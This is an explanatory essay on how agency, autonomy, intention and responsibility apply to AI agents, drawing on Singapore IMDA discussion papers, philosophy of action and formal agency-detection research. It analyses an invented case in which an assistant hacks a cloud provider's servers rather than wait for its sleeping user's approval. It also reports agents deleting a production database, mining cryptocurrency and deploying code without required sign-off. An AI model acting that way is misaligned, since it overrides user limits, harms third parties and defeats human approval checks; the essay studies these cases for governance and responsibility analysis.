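# Agency, autonomy, intention and responsibility in AI systems that act

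## What are these four words being asked to explain?

An AI agent is software in which a trained model chooses steps towards a goal that someone has given it and carries them out with tools, often for minutes or hours. Companies use such software to write code, answer customers and arrange calendars. People describe what it does with four words that are far older than computing: agency, autonomy, intention and responsibility. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers define these words differently and use them for different purposes. A program can be called an "AI agent" whether or not it has agency in any philosopher's sense.

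Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body, asked more than twenty members of the country's legal community to discuss who should answer for the harm that AI agents do. IMDA's resulting discussion paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), includes an invented case about a user called Alice. All four words are relevant to her case.

Company Y offers a personal assistant that operates a computer much as a person would, by clicking, typing and scrolling. Y's terms of use allow daily errands such as restaurant bookings and forbid illegal activities. They also make users responsible for whatever the assistant does, and warn that it may sometimes take unexpected actions. Alice, a careful customer, gives the assistant a secure link to a document hosted by a cloud provider, Z. The document contains her name, phone number and the details of a card with a payment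 limit. With every new task, she tells the assistant to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact, such as making a purchase or opening sensitive data that she has not already authorised.

One day Alice tells the assistant to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance at that time, so the assistant breaks into Z's servers to get the document. The break-in succeeds even though Z has taken the usual precautions for its industry. It prolongs Z's outage, costs Z money and exposes other people's documents to the public, and some of those people later lose money to identity thieves. Before the break-in, the model had written in its reasoning that this was a high-impact action and that it would have consulted Alice, but she was asleep and the class might soon be full.

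Similar incidents have been reported. IMDA points to a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite safeguards, and to another agent that started diverting processors to mine cryptocurrency. The working group also heard about a case much like Alice's, but without a burglary. An agent had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to approve the change, but he was off work in another time zone. The agent found a workaround and put the fix into the live system without his approval.

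### How an AI agent works

An AI agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which is a program that has learned statistical patterns from vast amounts of text and produces new text in response to input. By itself, the model can only produce output, which a person then has to use. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists what developers and companies add to turn a model into an agent. Instructions in ordinary language set its role and limits. Memory stores information from earlier exchanges or outside sources. Training in planning lets the model break a task into steps, and tools let it affect other systems by writing to files, querying databases or making payments.

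A loop joins these parts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as repeatedly gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. A conventional program called the harness keeps the loop running. In Alice's case, the harness would give the model her request, Y's standing instructions and a screenshot. The model produces text ending in a command, such as a click at a certain point, and a tool performs the click. The harness then adds a new screenshot to what the model has already received, and the model produces the next command. This continues until the task is finished or something stops it.

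So when Z's page failed to load, the failure became one more item in the model's input, and the next command depended on it. Nobody in the story wrote a rule telling the assistant to break in if the document was missing. Alice's instruction to ask first was also just one item in the input, whereas the limit on her card was outside the model and would have held whatever text the model produced. IMDA's framework also distinguishes controls written in a prompt from controls built into the surrounding system. The distinction matters for how one describes the night's events, since "the assistant disobeyed Alice" and "the prompt failed to constrain the model" describe the same sequence of steps.

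### Who stands around the agent

Several parties had a hand in that sequence. The tool maker supplied the software that carries out each click the model selects, and in the story this software worked perfectly. The developer trained the model, chose its training data and tested it for safety, without any way of knowing what Alice would one day ask for. The provider, Y, built the assistant out of the model and the tools, wrote further instructions and decided which features would let a person approve or stop a step. (Y may have used a ready-made platform for this, and then the platform's owner joins the list.)

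In many cases there is also a deployer, an organisation that uses the agent in its own business and decides which data it may access. Alice's case has no separate deployer. IMDA's group briefly considered treating Alice as a deployer as well, because she had set goals and constraints, but classified her only as the user, the person who gives the agent its tasks. Z is a third party. So are the people whose documents leaked, who controlled almost nothing except where they kept their files.

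One company can hold more than one of these roles. A developer that sells its own assistant to the public, for example, is also a provider. IMDA observes that developers have the most power to shape how a model behaves but know the least about where it will be used. Those closer to the task tend to know more about it but can change less of the model's underlying behaviour.

### Four questions about one night

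The word *agency* is used to ask whether the software acted. In a first rough sense, agency is the capacity to act, as opposed to merely undergoing events or passing them on. A storm that floods Z's server room causes an outage, but no one thinks the storm acted in the way a burglar does. People disagree about where the assistant belongs between the storm and the burglar. Some say that it acted, others that it was a tool through which people acted, and others that the actor was the whole arrangement of people, companies and programs. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* lends the last view some support, because it describes systems of co-ordinated agents as embedded in social settings and institutions, not as isolated artefacts. But being embedded in this way doesn't show that the whole arrangement acts, since a hammer is also embedded in a building trade.

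*Autonomy* concerns how independently the assistant worked. IMDA defines it as the degree to which a system operates without human intervention between instruction and outcome. By that measure the assistant was highly autonomous, since Alice gave one instruction and went to sleep. Autonomy in this sense is different from the range of things an agent can do, which IMDA calls its action-space. An agent with access to a whole computer might still need approval for every click. Alice's assistant had both a wide action-space and little supervision. Philosophers usually mean something more demanding by autonomy. They mean self-government, which is acting on ends or principles that are one's own and that one can revise. The assistant's independence that night was of the kind IMDA describes, because it worked out how to get Alice into the class but was pursuing her goal, not its own.

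An *intention* is what an actor aims at or is committed to doing, as distinct from what it merely foresees or causes. If the software can aim at anything, its aim in breaking in was to get the document. Exposing strangers' files served no purpose in the plan, and IMDA calls it inadvertent, so it would count as a side effect. The written reasoning is harder to interpret. It reads like the thoughts of someone who knows a rule and finds an excuse for breaking it, but IMDA warns that a model generates such text (its "chain of thought") as it generates any other text, and that the text may not accurately represent the steps that led to the action. The record proves that the model produced a sentence about consulting Alice before it produced the commands for the break-in. To claim that the assistant also *knew* it should have asked, we would need an account of what knowing would be for such a system.

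Who answers for it? This is the question of *responsibility*, and the word has several meanings that people run together constantly.

### Three senses of responsibility

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these meanings using a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

*Causal responsibility* means having brought something about. Porter and colleagues ask only whether a party was *a* cause, not whether it was the main one. They suggest a test known in law as NESS, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the result. In Alice's case, five conditions together produce the harm: her request, the midnight opening, Z's maintenance, the model's ability to break into a server, and the lack of any barrier that would have forced it to wait for her. Without Z's maintenance, the other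 four are not sufficient, so the maintenance is a cause. The same is true of Alice's request. Causal responsibility therefore takes little to establish, and even an event can have it.

*Moral responsibility* means being open to praise or blame, and it requires more. Porter and colleagues hold that a party must have been a cause, must have been able in practice to choose otherwise, and must not have acted in ignorance of consequences it could reasonably have foreseen. A party that meets these conditions is the author of what happened, but it is to blame only if it also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that others can expect. Alice clearly meets the first condition, but she was asleep and had asked the assistant to check with her, so whether she meets the rest is a separate question.

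*Legal responsibility* means being answerable under law, usually through liability, which is a duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. It overlaps with blame but does not always match it. Most crimes require a guilty state of mind, whereas strict liability, which many countries apply to defective products, requires no proof of fault. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for liability. *What's my role?* (2024), which applies their scheme to safety-critical systems, allows an exception that seems right: a party can be vicariously responsible for harm it did not help cause, as an employer can be when an employee is negligent.

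A fourth sense in Hart's scheme covers the responsibilities that come with a role. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military teams of people and machines, frames this as a question of whose duty it was to do something about a situation. Role responsibility covers what someone must do in the future as well as what they should have done in the past, and it is often a breach of one of these duties that makes someone open to blame or liability.

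Keeping these apart has practical value. Porter and colleagues mention guidance from England's health service, NHS England, that advises people who investigate patient-safety incidents not to use the word "cause" because it is strongly associated with blame and liability. Losing the word to this ambiguity is a serious drawback, because investigators need to find causes, and they could do so more freely if everyone understood that naming a cause does not mean blaming anyone.

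### What each profession wants from the words

Philosophers want to explain action and to justify blame. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 33 philosophy papers for software engineers, notes that "agency" in philosophy raises questions about intentionality and about whether an agent's mental states caused what it did. These questions bear on blame because we don't ordinarily blame someone for a movement that wasn't their own doing, such as stumbling after a push. A philosopher looking at Alice's case would therefore want to know whether the break-in was the assistant's own doing, even if Y had already paid everyone in full.

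A court can often leave that open. Lawyers have to assign consequences, and IMDA's group agreed on what should guide them: holding to account those who are at fault, compensating victims, deterring harmful conduct and leaving room for innovation. IMDA explains that when lawyers ask about the knowledge or intention behind an agent's act, they are asking whether the law can attribute it to the person or company the agent works for. If the agent follows its instructions, the law can "look through" it to whoever gave them. Alice's assistant departed from its instructions, which makes it hard to find any human intention behind the specific act. In the law of agency, an "agent" is a legal person with authority to act for another, called the principal. An AI agent is not a legal person, so calling it an agent doesn't establish whether its acts bind Alice or Y.

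Engineers need to specify and compare systems. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, describes two papers at the same AI conference that both put "agents" in their titles. One connected several language models to make medical decisions, and the other trained programs to play games such as hide and seek. A test built for one kind of agent is little help in evaluating the other, and researchers then struggle to compare or reproduce results. Bent proposes a scale of "agenticness", a word chosen to leave the philosophical concept of agency alone. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that send email and run commands, similarly makes no claims about moral agency and uses "responsibility" to mean the accountability of people and institutions. In Alice's case, an engineer might measure how often the assistant asks for confirmation when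 its instructions require it, and could publish that rate without taking a view on whether the assistant means to do anything.

None of these purposes is the correct one. Problems arise when a word moves from one profession to another and keeps its old implications. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, the report of a Canadian symposium of philosophers and AI researchers, describes how talk of "agents" slides into talk of "decisions", "choices" and even "intentions". IMDA's account of the Alice story has the agent "decide" to hack into Z, although the same paper holds that AI agents cannot meaningfully be accountable for anything. The two statements are consistent if "decide" means only that the model selected one step over others, but they will seem odd to a reader who takes the word in its everyday sense.

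### Definitions that trade places

There is no agreed definition of AI agents or agentic AI. Darous (2026), in *Agentic AI*, an overview for the French data protection authority, reports that the OECD found around ten competing definitions. Several published definitions use one of the four words to explain another. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a legal paper, proposes defining an agentic AI system as an "autonomous computational system" that pursues its goals by "autonomously" perceiving, planning and acting. It is hard to see what "agentic" adds to "autonomous" in that definition. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* defines agency as a capacity to act purposefully that includes the ability to "form intentions", so anyone who says an assistant has agency in that sense is also saying it can form intentions, perhaps without noticing.

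Sometimes one of these words is deliberately used in place of another. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an experimental study of how people assign causes, uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably because autonomy is the only component of agency that its scenarios vary. That is reasonable within an experiment, but anyone who quotes the results as findings about agency in general is claiming more than the scenarios tested.

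Cheong and colleagues quote a passage from the philosophical literature that links these words. According to the passage, questions about responsibility in AI presuppose that AI systems can do blameworthy things; if they can, they are agents; and if they are agents, they have or could have autonomy. Whether each step holds depends on which sense of the words one uses. A court could make Y pay for the break-in without supposing that the assistant did anything blameworthy, and the assistant could work all night without supervision while pursuing only the goal Alice had typed in.

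## What makes something an agent?

Whether Alice's assistant broke into Z's servers, or people used it to break in, depends partly on what a thing must be like to act at all. Most philosophers of action start from an answer that Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson developed in the 1950s and 1960s while asking how an action differs from something that merely happens.

### Acting for a reason

Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, imagines a naval officer who presses a button because he thinks it will summon a steward with tea. The button fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. The officer did not intend to sink a ship, but he did sink it, because what he did was intentional under another description, pressing the button. If a wave had thrown him against the button, the ship would still have sunk, but he would not have been the agent. Anscombe and Davidson therefore hold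 that an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description, even if it is unintentional under all the others.

We also count the consequences of an action among the things the agent did. Someone who flicks a switch, and so lights up the room and alerts a prowler, has done all three things, even if he didn't know about the prowler. Davidson calls this the "accordion effect", a name he takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, because we can stretch the description of an action to include more and more of its results. He points out that the effect applies only to agents. When a batter hits a ball through a window, we say that the batter, not the bat, broke the window, although the bat's movement was a cause.

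If Alice's assistant did anything intentionally that night, then exposing strangers' documents was also its action, though an accidental one. If it did nothing intentionally, it is like the bat, and the accordion effect applies to the people instead. Alice would have broken into Z by typing a request, and Y's staff by releasing the product. That sounds odd, but no odder than sinking a battleship by ordering tea. Davidson also considers a man who causes another man to intentionally shoot someone, and in that case we wouldn't conclude that the first man did the shooting. So whether the assistant acted intentionally affects what we can say Alice did, even before we consider blame.

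On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard theory, an event is intentional under a description when the agent's own reasons cause it in the right way. A person wants something and believes that a certain movement will get it, and the desire and belief together cause the movement. (Many philosophers now add intentions as a separate kind of state.) Davidson gives an example of reasons causing a movement in the wrong way. A climber holding another man on a rope intends to loosen his grip to save himself, and the intention unnerves him so much that his grip loosens by itself. His reason caused the movement, but he didn't loosen his grip intentionally. Philosophers have found it hard to say in general what the right way is.

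Software could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a coding agent writes that it plans to delete some old logs, and a faulty tool scans the text for file names and deletes the logs before the agent issues a command. The plan caused the deletion, but the agent didn't carry out the plan.

On this theory, whether an AI system is an agent depends on its mental states. However skilful its behaviour, the system acts only if it has internal states that count as desires and beliefs, and those states cause the behaviour because of their content. Most defenders of the standard theory are realists about such states. They think that a system has a belief only if it has an internal state that represents the world as being a certain way, and they expect it to be able to use such states as premises in reasoning. Davidson thought that only creatures with language could have beliefs and desires, which rules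 out cats. He considered language necessary for belief but not sufficient, so on his view the fluent language of today's models does not establish that they have beliefs. Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher who spoke at the Canadian symposium that Facal reports, denies that large language models have beliefs, desires or intentions at all. In her view, they reproduce patterns in linguistic data, and behaving like an agent is no evidence of having the mental states that agency requires.

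### Agents from the outside

Taking Daniel Dennett's intentional stance towards a system means treating it as having beliefs and desires and predicting what it will do if it acts on them. If the predictions succeed, the attribution is appropriate, so there is no need to search for inner states. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) uses this idea to classify everyday cases. Ascribing goals to a table does not help us predict its behaviour. A pocket calculator gives correct answers, but it does not consistently seek any state, so saying that it "wants to be correct" adds nothing to a description of how it works. Assuming that a chess program is trying to capture the queen, however, can help a player predict its next move better than anything they could work out from the code.

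Alice's assistant does well on Dennett's test of whether ascribing goals to a system helps predict its behaviour. Someone who assumed that it was trying to get her into the class could have predicted that it would look for another way to the document when Z's page failed to load. A tempting description can still fail this test. People describe even animated shapes in terms of desires and beliefs, as Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed in 1944. Dung adds, following Dennett, that the patterns of behaviour are objective, so a goal doesn't exist only in an interpreter's mind. It is harder to decide which goal to ascribe. Dung suggests that we can best predict a large language model by ascribing to it the goal of accurate text prediction, while Alice would say that her assistant's goal was to get her a place in the class. Each description helps with a different kind of forecast, so we can't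 tell from usefulness alone which goal the assistant had.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a test for agency in 2004 that does not refer to belief. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) summarises its criteria as interactivity (responding to surroundings), autonomy (working without constant outside direction) and adaptability (changing behaviour through experience). Floridi and Sanders apply these criteria at a chosen "level of abstraction", meaning a choice of which features of the system to observe. Someone who observes only the numbers that training fixed inside Alice's assistant sees no change during the night and correctly concludes that it is not adaptable at that level. Someone who observes its commands sees it fail at one route and switch to another, and correctly concludes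 that it is adaptable. Whether a system is an agent therefore has no answer until the person asking says what they are observing, and critics can fairly ask which choice matters when somebody has been harmed.

Floridi later described chatbots as showing "agency without intelligence", meaning that they respond to prompts without understanding. Formosa and colleagues quote this to support their view that AI systems are not agents, which is strange, because Floridi says that chatbots have agency and lack only intelligence. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* replies to Floridi. It rejects the "intelligence-free" part and proposes reserving the word "agent" for something that things can be "up to". This is a stricter requirement than interactivity or adaptability. When a program switches routes after a failure, for example, it may not be obvious that the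 switch was up to the program.

### Something at stake

Xabier Barandiaran, another speaker at the symposium, reverses Floridi's phrase and suggests that current AI may be *intelligence* without agency. In 2009 he and his colleagues set out three conditions for minimal agency, which *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Longin, 2020) explains. The system must distinguish itself from its environment, without relying on an observer to draw the boundary. It must be the source of changes in how it interacts with that environment. And it must regulate those interactions by norms it generates itself, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

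A bacterium meets all three. It keeps its metabolism going by swimming towards food and away from poison, and it dies if it does this badly enough. It need not picture a goal to do this. Barandiaran and his colleagues say that even very simple organisms have the intrinsic goal "to be". This gives the biological view a clear way to determine whose goal something is, a question Dennett's view leaves open. If Alice's assistant had failed to book the class, Alice would have missed it, but the assistant would have been no worse off.

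Longin argues that AI systems pass the test anyway. Their hardware or software sets them apart from their surroundings, they use computing resources to change things, and engineers program them to reach some goal, such as a low error rate. The last step doesn't work, because Longin's own account requires the norms to come from the system, and here they come from the engineers. Longin also finds the result too broad, since it would count all kinds of artificial systems as agents, however simple.

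A better objection to the biological view is that it risks settling by definition whether AI systems can be agents. Dung thinks an account of agency should leave room for agents with different origins and made of different materials, so that if AI systems turn out not to be agents, this is a discovery. A robot vacuum that returns to its dock when its battery runs low already does one small thing to keep itself going. It doesn't repair or rebuild itself as a cell does, but defenders of the biological view still have to explain which of these differences matters and why.

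### Agency as a profile

If agency has several ingredients, it may be a mistake to expect a single yes or no answer to whether a system is an agent. Dung describes five dimensions on which systems can differ, and most of these dimensions have a minimal and a more demanding level.

*Goal-directedness*, at its minimum, is the behaviour that Dennett's test picks out. At the higher level, the system represents how valuable outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and picks the action with the best expected result. A creature of habit doesn't reach this level, because it has only learned which actions tend to succeed. *Autonomy* starts with the ability to begin acting on one's own, and increases as the system relies more on what it has learned and less on what its designer built in. Dung uses *efficacy* to mean direct impact on the world, without someone else having to act on the system's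 output. A language model that only writes text lacks it. *Planning* is making decisions that depend on one another over time, which requires having learned that an action can be worth doing only because of what it makes possible later. *Intentionality* is acting for reasons, in roughly Davidson's sense. Dung thinks a system meets this standard if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, then endorse or revise them. None of these five dimensions requires consciousness by definition.

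Chai and Railton (2025), in the working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (updated July 2026), instead divide agency into seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. These work together in a cycle in which a system represents its situation and options, assigns expected values to the options in view of its goals, picks one, carries out a sequence of steps, and corrects its expectations when the result differs from them. Autonomy is the degree to which the system does all this without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has only the most basic disposition to respond, and Chai and Railton wouldn't credit it with much agency. But they see little reason to withhold the term "agent" from a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place on the reef to settle, or from a robot vacuum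 that learns the layout of a room.

The table applies Dung's definitions to four cases, the vacuum being of the kind that Chai and Railton describe. The ratings are rough.

| | Thermostat | Robot vacuum | Coding agent | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Borderline: holds one temperature steady | Minimal: keeps returning a changing floor to the same state | At least minimal; the higher level is an open question | High |
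| Autonomy | Minimal: switches by itself, learns nothing | Starts itself and learns a map | Usually waits for a task, but has learned most of what it does | High |
| Efficacy | Controls the heating without help | Cleans without help | Changes files and live systems, sometimes with a person approving steps | High for most people |
| Planning | None | Little or none | Long chains of dependent steps | High |
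| Acting for reasons | None | None | Disputed | High |

The thermostat rates higher on efficacy than a chatbot that can only write. But Dung holds that a system without any goal-directedness has no agency on the other dimensions either, so whether the thermostat has any agency depends on its borderline rating in the first row. The vacuum and the coding agent can't be ranked overall, because Dung counts one system as having more agency than another only if it is at least equal on every dimension and ahead on some. The vacuum starts work unprompted, while the coding agent plans far better. Tools give the coding agent the efficacy that Dung found missing in a language model by itself.

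Profiles make comparisons clearer, but someone still has to choose the dimensions. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, uses eight, including goal-directedness, embodiment and the capacity to reflect on one's own goals. A system that recommends videos scores high on the first and very low on the other two. Dung has no separate dimension for embodiment, so the same system would not score lower for lacking a body. For anyone who thinks that agents must be living bodies, much of the result therefore depends on which dimensions were chosen.

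### The case for saying no

Formosa and colleagues argue that current AI systems lack even basic agency, which they think doesn't require consciousness. They start from the bacterium, whose adjustments all serve its own survival. A trained model instead works to improve a score that its developers chose, and when it runs as an agent it also works on a task that a user typed. Its apparent goals are therefore other people's, and would still be if the system were more capable. Marion Korosec-Serfaty, who studies how people interact with AI, made a similar point at the symposium by drawing on Aristotle, who held that natural things have a source of purpose within them and artefacts get theirs from their makers.

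This is a strong argument, but Formosa and colleagues add weaker ones. They say that the goals of AI systems, seen from Dennett's stance, are more apparent than real. Dennett's followers would reject that contrast, since they think a goal that reliably predicts behaviour is as real as any goal can be. Formosa and colleagues also describe the systems as static and unable to adapt to new contexts. That fits a model whose training has ended, but it is less true of a model in a loop that runs a test, reads the error message and tries something else.

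In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) also rejects talk of agency for a political reason. He calls AI systems complex tools that carry out purposes set from outside. When they fail to do so, manufacturers and operators adjust them. He thinks calling them agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that build or buy them for their own ends. A headline such as "AI agent deletes database" does this, because it leaves out whoever gave the agent access. But this criticism is about how people talk, and it could be fair even if the software were an agent. The word also doesn't always have this effect, since we can call an employee an agent without forgetting the employer. Rehak also takes agency to require a conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. By that standard, a bear that steals food from campers is not an agent, but Formosa and colleagues use it as an example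 of an agent that nobody can blame.

### Means that nobody foresaw

The best evidence that these systems are more than mere tools is how they reach their goals. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without examples of human play. Chai and Railton report that it made entirely novel moves and that, according to its developers, it played better the less human input it had. Similarly, the coding agent in IMDA's discussion worked around the absent head of engineering without being told to.

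Surprising behaviour is weak evidence of agency by itself. Rehak attributes the sudden market crashes that high-frequency trading programs caused in 2012 to complex randomness or error. AlphaZero's surprising moves were different because they won games. When a system uses a method that its designers hadn't thought of, and the method suits the goal and the situation, it is hard to put this down to error, and saying that the designers chose the method explains nothing. Nor is such behaviour "pre-programmed", if that means that someone laid down the steps in advance. Chai and Railton think this freedom to choose the steps is the whole point of such systems. A driverless taxi, for example, would be no use if the passenger had to specify every turn.

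None of this affects the argument about ends. AlphaZero can find a new way to win, but it can't decide to prefer an interesting draw unless somebody changes what it is rewarded for. Chai and Railton accept that people still set most of the goals of current AI systems, and that the systems are free to choose only sub-goals and plans. Crook notes that the objective a developer writes down may not match the one they intended. A system can then pursue something that nobody wanted, but this mistake in specifying the objective doesn't give the system an end of its own.

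The argument about ends has to be tested on people too. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at the symposium, warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans, who are also shaped by biology and upbringing. The bacterium didn't choose survival either. So an end can be one's own even if it came from somewhere else. Formosa and colleagues compare AI systems to people whose values come from a severely oppressive upbringing, but this comparison weakens their argument, because such people plainly act even though they may have little self-government.

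The remaining argument against calling the system an agent is that nothing matters to it. This argument is close to Barandiaran's view, and is the one that better performance can't refute. On this view, an assistant that worked unsupervised for a month and found a hundred clever workarounds would still be pursuing only what others had asked for.

### What the disagreement turns on

Followers of Dennett can already accept the coding agent as an agent, because describing it in terms of goals helps to predict what it does. Realists who hold the standard theory need to know whether the model has internal states that represent outcomes and whether those states produce its commands. This is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to devise formal tests for it. Those who think an agent must have ends of its own would not consider either good predictions or the discovery of such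 states enough.

Dung deliberately leaves open whether an account of agency should capture what agency is or simply be useful for research and ethics. Sebo would ask which kind of agency a particular problem calls for, rather than whether AI systems are "really" agents. He separates minimal agency, which involves pursuing goals and adapting, from intentional agency, which adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and from rational agency, which adds the ability to revise these in response to reasons.

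The answer to who broke into Z's servers depends on intentional agency, because the accordion effect begins with something an agent does intentionally. Dennett's followers would say that we could have predicted the break-in from the assistant's goal, and that being predictable in this way is what it means for the assistant to have intended to get the document. A realist would reply that the prediction could come true without any such intention, and would want to see what was going on inside the model.

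## Can agency be detected or measured?

Engineers have tried to make agency testable, but the best-known definition in their field doesn't help much because it rules out almost nothing. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) counts a thing as an agent if it "can be viewed as" sensing its surroundings and using effectors, such as hands or motors, to change them. A thermostat qualifies, and so does a mousetrap, which senses a weight on its plate and acts on the mouse. The words "can be viewed as" also make agency depend on the observer. This does little harm in a textbook for people who want to build programs.

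Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, list this definition alongside six later ones from computer science, most of which are narrower. Franklin and Graesser (1997) require an autonomous agent to pursue "its own agenda", while Wooldridge (1999) describes agents as meeting their "design objectives", which are presumably the designer's. Neither phrase provides a way to check whether a system is pursuing anything. Three groups of researchers, each with members at DeepMind, have since proposed ways to check.

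### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a comparison of two kinds of prediction. An observer can describe a system as a device, by giving a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, or as an agent, by naming a goal and predicting that the system will mostly take the best step towards it.

Their example is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device rule gives the triangle's next move from its last move and the kind of square in front of it. Each agent hypothesis has the triangle heading for one of the balloons, with some rate of mistakes. The observer works out how probable the actual path would be under each family of hypotheses, averaging over its members. If both families start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

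P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was more than 200 million times as probable under the device hypotheses as under the agent hypotheses. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was over 900 times as probable under the agent hypotheses. Agency was also the better explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because simple reactions to the nearest square would rarely have got it there.

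The result depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. On one run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. This was terrible navigation for an agent with a single fixed goal, so the device rules fitted better. When Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that occasionally changed goals, the same moves became strong evidence of agency.

A thermostat is a borderline case on this test, because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of it. The network that picks moves in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is a much clearer case. It only reacts to the board, but describing its reactions would take a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short.

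### Rewiring the heater

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might seem to aim at stopping the water if judged only by what it does, but it is not an agent by this definition because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

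They imagine a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four, choosing right gives it a chance of only 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, so a mouse that has learned about the ice should choose left. If it does, its choices depend on their consequences.

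In the full procedure, the experimenter runs many such experiments, each time changing how one part of the situation works, holding the others fixed, and checking whether the mouse's policy changes. To tell ends from means, the experimenter also cuts a part off from its later effects. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, a mouse that only wants cheese will stop adapting to changes in the ice. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure identifies agents correctly under certain assumptions. One is that every agent always picks its best policy, which real systems often fail to do.

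Suppose an electrician rewires a heater so that it cools the room, but leaves the thermostat as it was. When the room gets too cold, the thermostat switches the heater on, which makes the room colder still, so the thermostat keeps the heater on. The thermostat follows the same rule even though switching on the heater now has the opposite effect, so it isn't an agent under this definition. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They reach the same conclusion about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. The trained program's policy is fixed and generally fails the test, but the training process passes.

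A language model's weights, the numbers set in training, are frozen too. But suppose an AI agent built on such a model controls a room's temperature with two commands, "heat" and "cool", and someone swaps them. The agent issues "heat", reads that the room has become colder, and uses "cool" from then on. Someone could also tell the agent about the swap in its prompt, as they would tell a person.

Whether the agent's policy has changed depends on what we observe, as with Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction. The function from all the text so far to the next command is fixed, but the way the agent controls the room has changed. The agent's input includes a record of what its own commands did, and it uses that record to correct them. This seems to be the kind of adaptation the definition is about, even though a sceptic could compare the agent to a thermostat, whose fixed rule also gives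 different outputs for different inputs. It is therefore reasonable to say that the running agent passes, at least for changes it can detect, although the weights alone fail. The training process also passes if the developer would have trained the model differently for a different world.

Even the number of agents in a system can depend on how finely we model it. In one common training set-up, an "actor" chooses actions using feedback from a "critic", which learns to predict rewards. Kenton and colleagues find two agents with different aims when they model the parts separately, and one agent when they model the system more coarsely. Their procedure also merges a person and a robot into one agent if the two have exactly the same goal. They regard this as a mistake to be fixed. It is a problem for AI assistants, because an assistant designed to pursue what its user wants could be counted as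 part of the same agent as the user.

### Scoring the pursuit of a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) returns to Dennett's idea of prediction, but gives a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. In one example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is to the left or the right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The score takes three steps to calculate.

1. Assign values to the outcomes. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1.
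2. Predict what mice of every level of competence would do if they pursued those values and were otherwise as random as possible. Here the chance of going towards the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^−β), where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues it. The value β = 0 gives a coin toss, and β = ln 2 gives 0.8, which fits this mouse best.
3. Compare the best-fitting prediction with a coin toss, using the average logarithm of the probability that each gave to what the mouse did. The prediction gets 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. The coin toss gets ln 0.5, or about −0.69.

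The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. If the goal is unknown, the researchers search a class of possible goals for the one that gives the highest score.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the location of the cheese predicts the mouse's behaviour just as well. Similarly, the thermostat with the rewired heater makes the worse choice every time, so it could score as highly for temperature control as it did before the rewiring. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such cases a negative score.

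Scores also depend on how hard the goal is. When the researchers tested programs that played a small grid game perfectly, the score was 37.8 with one goal square but 18.9 with four. Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of pursuing it, because more ways of behaving lead to it. A low score may therefore mean that the task was easy, or that nobody thought to include the program's actual goal.

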